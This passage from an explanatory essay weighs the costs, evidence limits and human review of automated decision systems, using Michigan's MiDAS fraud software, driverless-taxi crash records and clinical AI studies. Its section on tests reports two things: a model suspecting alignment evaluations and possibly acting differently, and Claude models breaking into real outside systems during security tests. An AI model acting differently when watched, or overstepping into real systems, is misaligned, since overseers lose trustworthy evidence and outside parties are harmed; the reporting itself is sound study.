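| Person | 4% × 1,000 = 40 | 0 | 25 | 65 |
| Machine, if people discover its errors as quickly | 2% × 1,000 = 20 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
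| Machine, if people discover its errors later | 2% × 3,000 = 60 | 0 | 1 | 61 |
| The same machine, with a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 1,000,000 | 60 | 100 | 1 | 161 |

The machine in the last row still makes half as many ordinary errors as the person, but costs well over twice as much. To cost less than the person, it would have to cause the large loss less than once in 250,000 cases. A trial of 1,000 cases would have about a 90% chance of containing no such loss, and testers would then probably conclude that the machine was the better choice.

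### When to pass a case to a person

Nobody has to choose the person or the machine for every case, because the machine can handle some cases and pass the rest on. Once it has processed a case, there are two options. Letting its answer stand has an expected cost of *p* × *C*, where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong and *C* is the cost of an error. Asking a person costs *r*, which includes the labour and the expected cost of the person's own mistakes. The machine should therefore act alone only if:

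*p* × *C* < *r*, or equivalently *p* < *r* ÷ *C*

In the example, *r* is 65 and *C* is 3,000, so the machine should refer a case to a person when its chance of error is above about 2.2%. Suppose its average error rate of 2% comes from equal numbers of easy cases, with a 0.5% error rate, and hard cases, with a 3.5% error rate. If the machine decides every case, the average cost is 61. If it refers the hard cases, the average falls to 41. This saving depends on how well the person does on the hard cases. If the person got 8% of them wrong, asking would cost 105 per case, the same as accepting the machine's answer.

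Chow published a version of this rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives its form for yes-or-no questions, where a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and handing the case over has a penalty of *c*. The system should answer "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 1 − *c*, "no" if it is below *c*, and otherwise hand the case over. If *c* is 0.2, it hands over every case where the probability of "yes" is between 20% and 80%.

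A second version allows for the fact that acting wrongly and failing to act can do different amounts of harm. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. There were four possible outcomes, because the program could act or not, and the user could want help or not. If *L* is what the user loses when the program acts unasked and unwanted, and *G* is what the user gains when it acts and the help is welcome, then acting and waiting have equal expected value when:

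*p* × *G* = (1 − *p*) × *L*, which gives *p* = *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*)

If an unwanted action does 99 times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should act only when it estimates that *p*, the probability that the user wants the help, is above 99%. LookOut could also ask the user when its estimate fell between the thresholds for doing nothing and for acting.

Both versions fail if the system's confidence is badly calibrated. Suppose the machine in the example reports a 1% chance of error on a group of cases where it is wrong 5% of the time. The rule compares an expected cost of 30 with the 65 for asking a person, so the machine acts alone, even though the true expected cost is 150. No one sees these cases, because the machine passes on only the ones it reports as doubtful.

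*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and passed-on cases when the probabilities contain mistakes, and proposed a separate threshold for each type of answer. Accurate probabilities are especially hard to get from deep neural networks, according to *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023).

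Small mistakes in a system's probability estimates often do no harm. With *c* at 0.2, the system should answer "yes" whether the true probability of "yes" is 88% or 96%. But high stakes move the threshold to a point where small mistakes matter. If an error costs 1,000,000 and asking a person costs 65, the system should act alone only when its chance of error is below about 1 in 15,000. It would have to tell a 1-in-10,000 risk from a 1-in-20,000 risk, and few systems can do that reliably. For the worst errors, it is probably safer to decide which cases go to a person by something anyone can observe, such as the size of a payment, than by the system's confidence.

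### Severity

Averaging a large loss over many cases is reasonable if someone can absorb the loss when it happens. An insurer with millions of customers can count a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 1,000,000 as a cost of 100 per case, but a small firm might go bankrupt the first time it loses that much. Averaging is even less satisfactory when the loss is a death, because cheaper service for 10,000 other people doesn't compensate the person who died. In such cases it makes more sense to set a maximum acceptable probability for the worst outcome, and to compare average losses only among the options that stay below it.

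The average also depends on the values assigned to harms that people weigh very differently, such as a month in jail. One remedy is to repeat the comparison across a range of values, as Rambachan and Ludwig did for bail. If a small change in the value assigned to an error changes the result, the comparison gives little support to either choice.

### Reversibility

Reversibility is how fully, quickly and cheaply people can undo the effects of a decision, which is different from how severe those effects are. A bank that wrongly freezes a customer's account causes a serious problem but can fix most of it within hours by unfreezing the account. A hospital that sends one patient's records to a stranger may cause less trouble that day but can't undo the disclosure. XCON's configuration errors were neither severe nor hard to undo.

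According to a commentary on AI agents published by Mondaq, agents that work in someone's mailbox or files usually leave a way to recover from mistakes, even if it involves an embarrassing apology. The commentary puts payments, physical actions and regulated advice among the most consequential uses, and advises companies to start with personal tasks and internal processes.

Developers can make many errors easier to undo without making the system more accurate. Horvitz recommended that uncertain software do less but do it correctly, so that users have less to undo. When the scheduling assistant LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. An agent could archive a record instead of deleting it, or hold a suspicious payment instead of rejecting it. These measures help only if someone who could recognise the mistake reviews the decision while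 it can still be undone.

### How long errors stay hidden

A reversible error can become permanent if nobody discovers it in time. A frozen account is a nuisance for an afternoon, but after two months the customer may have lost a home. Delay also increases the number of people affected:

People harmed = cases per day × error rate × days until someone corrects the fault

A system that decides 1,000 cases a day and gets 2% of them wrong harms 140 people if its operator takes a week to find and fix the fault, and 7,300 if the operator takes a year. The delay varies greatly between tasks. A driverless taxi's collision is obvious at once, but a missed eye disease can stay hidden for a year or more.

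Complaints reveal errors only if the people affected know about them and have a reason to object. Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, describes an automated system at the US Veterans Administration that rated veterans' disabilities and substantially overestimated the benefits they were due. Staff overrode only 2% of 1.4 million ratings. Veterans who received too much had little reason to complain, so the agency could not have relied on complaints to find the fault.

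### Who bears the harm

In the worked example, the machine saves its operator 24 in handling costs on every case, but the cost of errors may fall on somebody else. An operator that counted only its own spending would compare 25 with 1 and choose the machine, even in the version where the full cost is 161. Making the operator pay for the harm corrects this, but only for errors that the victims can discover and prove.

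The same loss also does more damage to some people than to others. Losing $1,000 might inconvenience someone with savings but lead to eviction for someone without. An estimate of the average harm from an error in the general population will therefore be too low for a system that mostly makes decisions about poor people. Consent matters too, because a driverless taxi can injure pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, as well as passengers who chose to ride in it.

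### The same error in many places

Copies of one system tend to make the same mistake everywhere, unlike people in different offices. Suppose 100 offices each handle 1,000 cases a year, and their staff independently get 2% wrong. The total will almost always be between 1,900 and 2,100 errors. Now suppose all the offices use one machine. It has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that makes it wrong on a fifth of cases, and it makes no errors if the flaw is absent. The expected number of errors is still 2,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 20,000.

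The expected harm is equal only if each error does the same harm, and errors that arrive together usually do more. An appeals office staffed for 2,000 mistakes a year would take years to deal with 20,000, and the wrong decisions would stay in force while people waited. A second opinion is also less useful if the second office runs the same system. A flaw in shared software is harder to notice because it changes every office's figures in the same way, whereas an office whose staff refuse too many claims stands out from the others.

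Identical errors do have the advantage that people can repair them together. Once a developer finds the flaw, one update can fix it everywhere, and the records may show which cases it affected. There is no similar way to find the cases that 100 tired examiners got wrong. A shared system is therefore easier to accept where people can find errors quickly and undo them. Where they can do neither, it is safer to keep some offices on a different method so that someone can compare the results.

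### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software to accuse people of fraud and collect money from them, often without a person reviewing the accusation. The software, called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. According to Charette, the agency spent $44.4 million on it to replace a 30-year-old computer system, pay benefits only to eligible people, and eliminate more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff.

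The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, described the process, which worked as follows:

1. The software looked for discrepancies between a claimant's records and the wages that employers had reported.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 days on paper.
3. If the claimant did not reply in time, it recorded deliberate fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same result, even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional.
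4. It demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpaid amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it sent a demand for payment, then seized tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from the claimant's wages.

Fraud requires intent, which the software could not determine, and the agency used a claimant's silence as a proxy for it. The agency knew very little about claimants who had not replied, so the deferral rule would have sent their cases to an examiner. If a false accusation does $5,000 of harm and an examiner's decision costs $100 in all, the software should act alone only when its chance of error is below 2%.

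The actual error rate was far higher. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reported the results of a review that covered 49,910 people. For fraud findings that nobody had appealed, the results were:

| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share the agency reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
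| The software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| The software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The better estimate of the error rate is 85%. The often-cited figure of 93% came from an earlier review of only some of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. The software had therefore often correctly detected an overpayment but misidentified the reason for it, which determined the penalty.

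The errors were also correlated, because every case went through the same rules. The court found that staff who made fraud findings used those rules too, which may help explain why the agency also reversed so many of the findings that involved an investigator. When the agency lacked better information, one rule let it spread a worker's earnings evenly over a period. One claimant's file showed wages of $733.45 for every week from April 5 to June 28, 2014.

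The consulting firm CSG Government Solutions had recommended that the software only suggest decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency did not follow this advice. The firm had also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the penalty was too harsh.

Several things delayed the discovery of the errors. The agency sent some notices to old addresses, and posted others to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. One claimant, Michelle Davison, said she learned of the finding only when the government took her tax refund. The number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold, but the agency called the system a success. FOX 17 (2016) reported that the backlog of appeals passed 26,000 cases in April 2015, four months before the agency stopped the automatic findings. On average, each extra month added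 about 1,500 accusations that the agency later withdrew.

The agency also had a financial reason not to look for errors, because a false accusation could appear in its accounts as income. Charette reports that the money the agency held from fraud findings and fines rose from around $3 million to more than $69 million in a little over a year. The claimants, many of whom had recently lost their jobs, bore the harm.

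The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He appealed on time, but the agency still seized his tax refund in June 2015. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been eligible for his benefits and had not misled anyone, and it later returned the money.

By August 2017 the agency was repaying more than $20.8 million, but refunds could not undo all the harm, because some people had already lost their homes or gone bankrupt. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that claimants could sue the state for damages. In January 2024, more than eight years after the agency stopped the automatic findings, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 claimants (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).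 Carr wrote later that year that many claimants were still failing credit checks.

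## How much evidence can be gathered before release

If an examiner had checked 20 of the Michigan software's fraud findings by hand before the agency switched it on, about 17 would probably have been wrong. A small sample is enough to reveal errors that common. Rare errors are much harder to find, and in high-stakes work they are often the ones that cause deaths. The evidence a developer can gather before release therefore depends on how often the harmful event happens and how many cases the domain can supply.

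### The rule of three

Suppose a system handles *n* cases in a trial without failing. Its true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero, because a system that fails occasionally can get through a trial by luck. If the cases are independent, the chance of that is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually want 95% confidence, so they look for the failure rate at which a clean trial would have had only a 5% chance:

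1. Set (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take the natural logarithm of both sides, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.
3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *n* × *p* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

By the "rule of three", the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. A thousand trials without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 333.

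The machine in the earlier cost example was cheaper than a person only if it caused its large loss less than once in 250,000 cases. Showing that would take 750,000 cases without such a loss. A screening service that sees 1,000 patients a day could reach that number in about two years, but a surgical unit that does 200 operations a year would need 3,750 years.

The rule also assumes that the system stays the same throughout the trial, that the trial cases resemble those in use, and that testers notice every failure. If a trial of a screening program ends before the missed diseases come to light, its record will show no failures even though some occurred.

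### Deaths on the road

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles Americans drove. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

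They also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to answer harder questions, and did the same for injuries and crashes. The times in brackets are for the same fleet.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
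| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| The rate is 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

Even the 275 million figure is optimistic, because cars safer than human drivers could easily fail the test. Over that distance, cars as dangerous as human drivers would be involved in three deaths on average and would have a 5% chance of none. Cars twice as safe would have a 22% chance of none, and cars ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. If one death occurred, the developer would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

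The fatality rate of human drivers also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock point out that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved, so a test lasting decades would end up comparing driverless cars with human drivers of the past. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish the safety of driverless cars before release.

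### Detection rates

Developers need far fewer cases to measure something that happens often. Suppose they expect a screening program to detect 87% of patients who have a disease, and want to measure that rate to within 5 percentage points. The usual formula, with *d* for the margin of error, is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*² = 3.84 × 0.87 × 0.13 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 174

All 174 patients must have the disease, because healthy patients can't show whether the program misses it. If one in ten of the people screened has the disease, the developers need about 1,740 participants, and if one in 100 has it, they need about 17,400. These numbers are manageable, so a single clinical trial could test a program like IDx-DR before its release.

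A trial of this size supports little beyond a claim about the average patient. For a group that makes up a tenth of the 174 patients, the margin of error is about 16 points, so the program could be much worse for that group without anyone knowing. Narrowing the overall margin from 5 points to 1 would take 25 times as many patients.

### Life-critical software

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem earlier with flight software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

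The two NASA researchers then examined two methods that engineers hoped would shorten the wait. One was to fix bugs as they were found and extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate. In one experiment, a program failed on about 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug would cause failures less often than the last, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

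The other method was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the chance of a failure in any given hour is about one in 93 million. If the failures are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

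Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places, so separately written versions of a program are unlikely to fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than chance would produce. Those programs were fairly unreliable, so shared failures were common enough to see. With very reliable programs, testers could run the versions for 100 years, see no shared failure, and still be wrong about the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. AI models used to check one another may also fail together, particularly if they learned from similar data.

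Butler and Finelli allow one exception. A system that receives one input a day could be tested to the same standard in about 16 months, if each test took a tenth of a second. Many AI systems are closer to this than to flight software, because they make separate decisions that developers can test quickly on stored cases. But each test also requires a known right answer, so testing is limited by the number of labelled cases instead of by time. A hospital can't collect millions of confirmed diagnoses of a disease that only a few thousand people have.

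### Ways round the limit

Developers have several ways to gather more evidence without waiting for rare disasters, and each depends on an assumption that can fail.

Injuries happen about 70 times as often as deaths on US roads, so developers can count injuries and infer something about deaths. The inference holds only if the machine's minor and severe failures occur in the same proportion as people's. A system could have fewer minor accidents than people but more severe ones, for example if it handles ordinary traffic perfectly but fails to recognise an unusual obstacle at full speed.

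A simulator can test software in thousands of dangerous situations a day. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids the mistakes that kill people now. However, a collection of human crashes leaves out situations that people handle easily and software doesn't, and engineers can only simulate situations they have thought of.

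In **silent running**, the system makes decisions on real cases but only people's decisions take effect, and developers compare the two afterwards. This puts nobody at risk from the software. It works well for reading eye scans, because the reading doesn't change what is in the patient's eye. It works less well when decisions change what happens next. If the software would have braked and the driver swerved, nobody can observe what would have happened if the car had braked, just as nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done on release. Early developers of driverless cars had the same problem when trained operators took over in an emergency, and they had to work out afterwards whether the car would have crashed.

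In a **staged release**, the developer starts with few users in easy conditions and expands if nothing goes wrong. In Denver, Waymo began with employees behind the wheel and later sent its cars out empty, before the public could ride in them, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026). Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies like this, along with regulations that officials revise as evidence arrives.

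Staged release produces the most realistic evidence, but early users carry the risk. After 1,000 cases without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, so the next 10,000 cases could include 30 failures. That may be acceptable if a failure means a delayed appointment, but not if it means a death. Each stage also has to last long enough for failures to appear. Evidence from one stage may not apply to the next, because expansion usually brings in new kinds of cases.

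### Formal proof

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which no amount of testing can do. An engineer writes down exactly what the software must or must never do, then proves that the code meets this specification. A computer can check each step of the proof.

Formal verification used to be rare because it took so much effort. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. One result is that single-threaded test programs built from a library for a type of computer chip cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The effort required is now a much weaker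 reason not to demand a proof of properties like these.

Formal proof suits rule-based code much better than learned networks. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only if engineers design the system to be proved, and nobody sets the weights of a large neural network that way. A bigger obstacle is specifying what to prove. An engineer can define a memory error precisely, but nobody has a precise definition of a photograph that shows diabetic retinopathy, or of a pedestrian who is about to step into the road.

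A proof also shows only that a system meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. Engineers could in principle have proved that Michigan's fraud software applied its rules correctly to every claimant, but the software would still have accused tens of thousands of innocent people.

Developers can still prove properties of the ordinary code around a learned system. For instance, a network might recommend an insulin dose while a short program, proven correct, refuses any dose above a fixed limit. The proof limits how wrong the dose can be, but it doesn't show that the dose is right.

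### The record of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis provide the largest public body of evidence about a high-stakes autonomous system, although nearly all of it comes from one company. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) puts the fleet at about 4,000 vehicles, 40 times the size of the fleet that Kalra and Paddock imagined.

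Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The estimate uses police records and mileage for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same counties, with more weight on the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo counts every crash its cars are involved in, whoever was at fault. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that 32% go unreported.

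| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo's cars had about three serious injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Roughly one in 60 of Waymo's injury crashes was serious, compared with one in 18 for human drivers. The difference favours Waymo here, but it shows that the human ratio of minor to severe harm can't be assumed to hold for autonomous systems.

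The comparison has weaknesses. Waymo chose the method, although an earlier version appeared in a peer-reviewed journal as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), and Waymo releases the data so others can repeat the analysis. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, which affects crash rates. It pools all versions of the software, so a dangerous update could go unnoticed among millions of miles driven on older versions. Critics cited by Infobae also object that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

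A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, partly answers the last objection. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reduction against all human-driven cars was 92%, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

The best independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers counted only the 22% of crashes in the companies' reports that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco,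 but in Austin, where there were few miles, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

Other companies, such as Zoox, don't publish how many miles their cars drive without a human driver, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. IIHS therefore warned that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. A raw count of accidents can't replace a crash rate. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it added cars, while its crash rate per mile fell.

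There is still too little evidence about deaths. Westword counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo's cars by August 2026. In two, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind, and in the third a human driver hit a pedestrian, whose body struck an empty Waymo. Nobody judged the Waymo to be at fault. At the national rate for 2013, human drivers would also have had about three deaths over 271 million miles. The comparison is rough, because that rate includes freeways and country roads and counts deaths instead of collisions. Even without these problems, a count of three is consistent with a true rate anywhere from a fifth of the human rate to three times that rate. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

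There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers on city streets. Most of the known problems involve unusual situations that rarely end in an injury, so they hardly affect the crash rates.

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, but in 2025 a driverless Waymo drove around one near children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before without being reported, since Waymo's cars had already driven over 100 million miles. The school district in Austin documented 19 violations. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software, but NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the violations had come after the company said the update was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US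 opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo answered that it had received no citations since March. This is more reassuring if its cars have met many stopped buses since then, but a count of citations doesn't show how many they met.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another recall, of cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road.

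The most serious restriction concerns freeways. Waymo's safety comparison leaves them out because the company has driven few miles on them. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, paused that service in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. In November, after three cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway service across the country and issued further recalls. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway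 lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company knew of no collisions or injuries in closed freeway lanes.

Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets could not show how Waymo's cars would behave around freeway construction, a clear case of distribution shift. California's response shows staged release working roughly as it should, though late. The state withdrew permission for the conditions where the evidence was bad, while Waymo kept driving on the streets where it had a good record.

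### When a test differs from use

All these calculations assume that a system behaves in a test as it will in use. Unlike a self-driving car, a general-purpose language model may suspect that it is being tested and act differently. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. Good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence of how the model will behave when it thinks the consequences are real.

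Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A thousand trials without a failure put the failure rate below 1 in 333 only if the system behaves the same way in real use as it did in the trials.

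## Whether human review reduces the errors

When developers can't gather enough evidence that a system is safe, the usual remedy is to have a person approve its decisions. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes this as the default safeguard in US policy on government AI, from the White House's national framework to state bills. It works only if the person catches the machine's mistakes without adding many new ones. Reviewers do that in some domains but make the results worse in others.

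### Errors removed and errors added

A reviewer can correct a wrong decision or overturn a right one. If *m* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the share of its wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of its right decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns, then:

Error rate after review = *m* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*) × *f*

Suppose the machine errs on 2% of cases, and the reviewer corrects half of those errors but overturns 1.5% of the correct decisions. In 10,000 cases, the reviewer removes 100 errors and adds 147, which raises the error rate from 2% to 2.47%. The machine makes 49 correct decisions for every wrong one, so even a reviewer who rarely overturns correct decisions can add more errors than they remove.

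Review lowers the error rate only if *f* is below *m* × *c* ÷ (1 − *m*). The table compares machines of different quality with the same reviewer.

| Machine's error rate | Error rate after review | Highest *f* at which review does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.35% | 5.6% |
| 2% | 2.47% | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 1.74% | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 1.55% | 0.05% |

A reviewer who was valuable when a system was new can become a source of errors after the system has been updated a few times, even if the reviewer is still just as good at the job.

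These figures count all errors equally, but some errors are often worse than others. In cancer screening, wrongly overturning an all-clear sends a healthy patient for another test, while correcting a false all-clear may save a life. If each corrected error saves 10,000 and each mistaken correction costs 500, reviewing the 10,000 cases saves 1,000,000 and costs 73,500, plus the reviewer's time. The review is then well worth doing, even though it increases the number of errors.

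Review also works better when the reviewer sees only the cases where the machine is most likely to be wrong, as under the deferral rule. Suppose 10% of cases contain 70% of the machine's errors, so that it is wrong in 14% of those cases. If the reviewer sees only those, the overall error rate falls from 2% to about 1.4%, whereas having the same person review every case would raise it.

### People and AI together

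*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to how review works in practice. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

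The result depended on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. Where people were better, the combination of the two outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with an effect size of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the earlier analysis to cover generative AI and includes 420 papers, nearly all of them new. AI agents searched for and read the studies, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. The second figure rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 measurements included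 the AI working alone. Still, the two analyses agree despite covering different studies and different kinds of AI.

Results vary so much between experiments that neither average is a good prediction for a particular task. Individual experiments are more informative, and several involve doctors.

In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, the physicians' median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In *From Tool to Teammate*, researchers tried to improve how clinicians and AI work together, in a study of 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and then the AI summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who worked this way did better than those with ordinary resources, but no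 better than the AI alone.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) is the best example of reviewers improving on a machine. The researchers chose six complicated sepsis cases in which their AI tended to do worse than doctors, and gave 228 critical care physicians its advice on them. A panel of five experts had already rated every possible treatment. When the AI recommended a single plan, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had followed every recommendation. They often improved a poor recommendation by choosing a treatment close to it.

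| Task | People alone | People with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Diagnosis, Goh's trial | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Diagnosis with an AI summary | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Treating complicated sepsis | 47.1% | 56.3% | 31.8% |

The hotel and bird experiments, both from the 2024 meta-analysis, used the same design and equally accurate AI. The AI did better than people in the top three rows and worse in the other two. In the sepsis row, the difference between 47.1% and 56.3% was not statistically significant.

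Doctors can also go wrong by ignoring good advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had 101 US doctors write plans for cases that generalists had originally sent to specialists. The scoring gave more weight to mistakes that could do more harm. Doctors with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those without AI, but still scored below many AI systems alone, mainly because they left out appropriate steps that the AI had suggested. Adding all of its suggestions to their own plans would have raised their scores above the AI's.

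Larger gains are possible where doctors start further behind. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), physicians who reviewed an AI's recommendations raised their adherence to clinical guidelines from 50.5% to 70.0% and made very few harmful changes. Adherence doubled on specialist cases, from 30.2% to 60.4%. Part of the gain may be in documentation only, because doctors tend to write short notes that omit steps they would take.

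All of these studies used written cases that gave the AI the relevant facts. A doctor on a ward also has to notice what nobody wrote down. The studies are good evidence that a doctor's approval does not automatically make an AI's answer safer, but weak evidence that the AI would do as well alone on a ward.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening is the strongest real-world case for keeping people involved. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that system or to one in which an AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan and helped them find suspicious areas.

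| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
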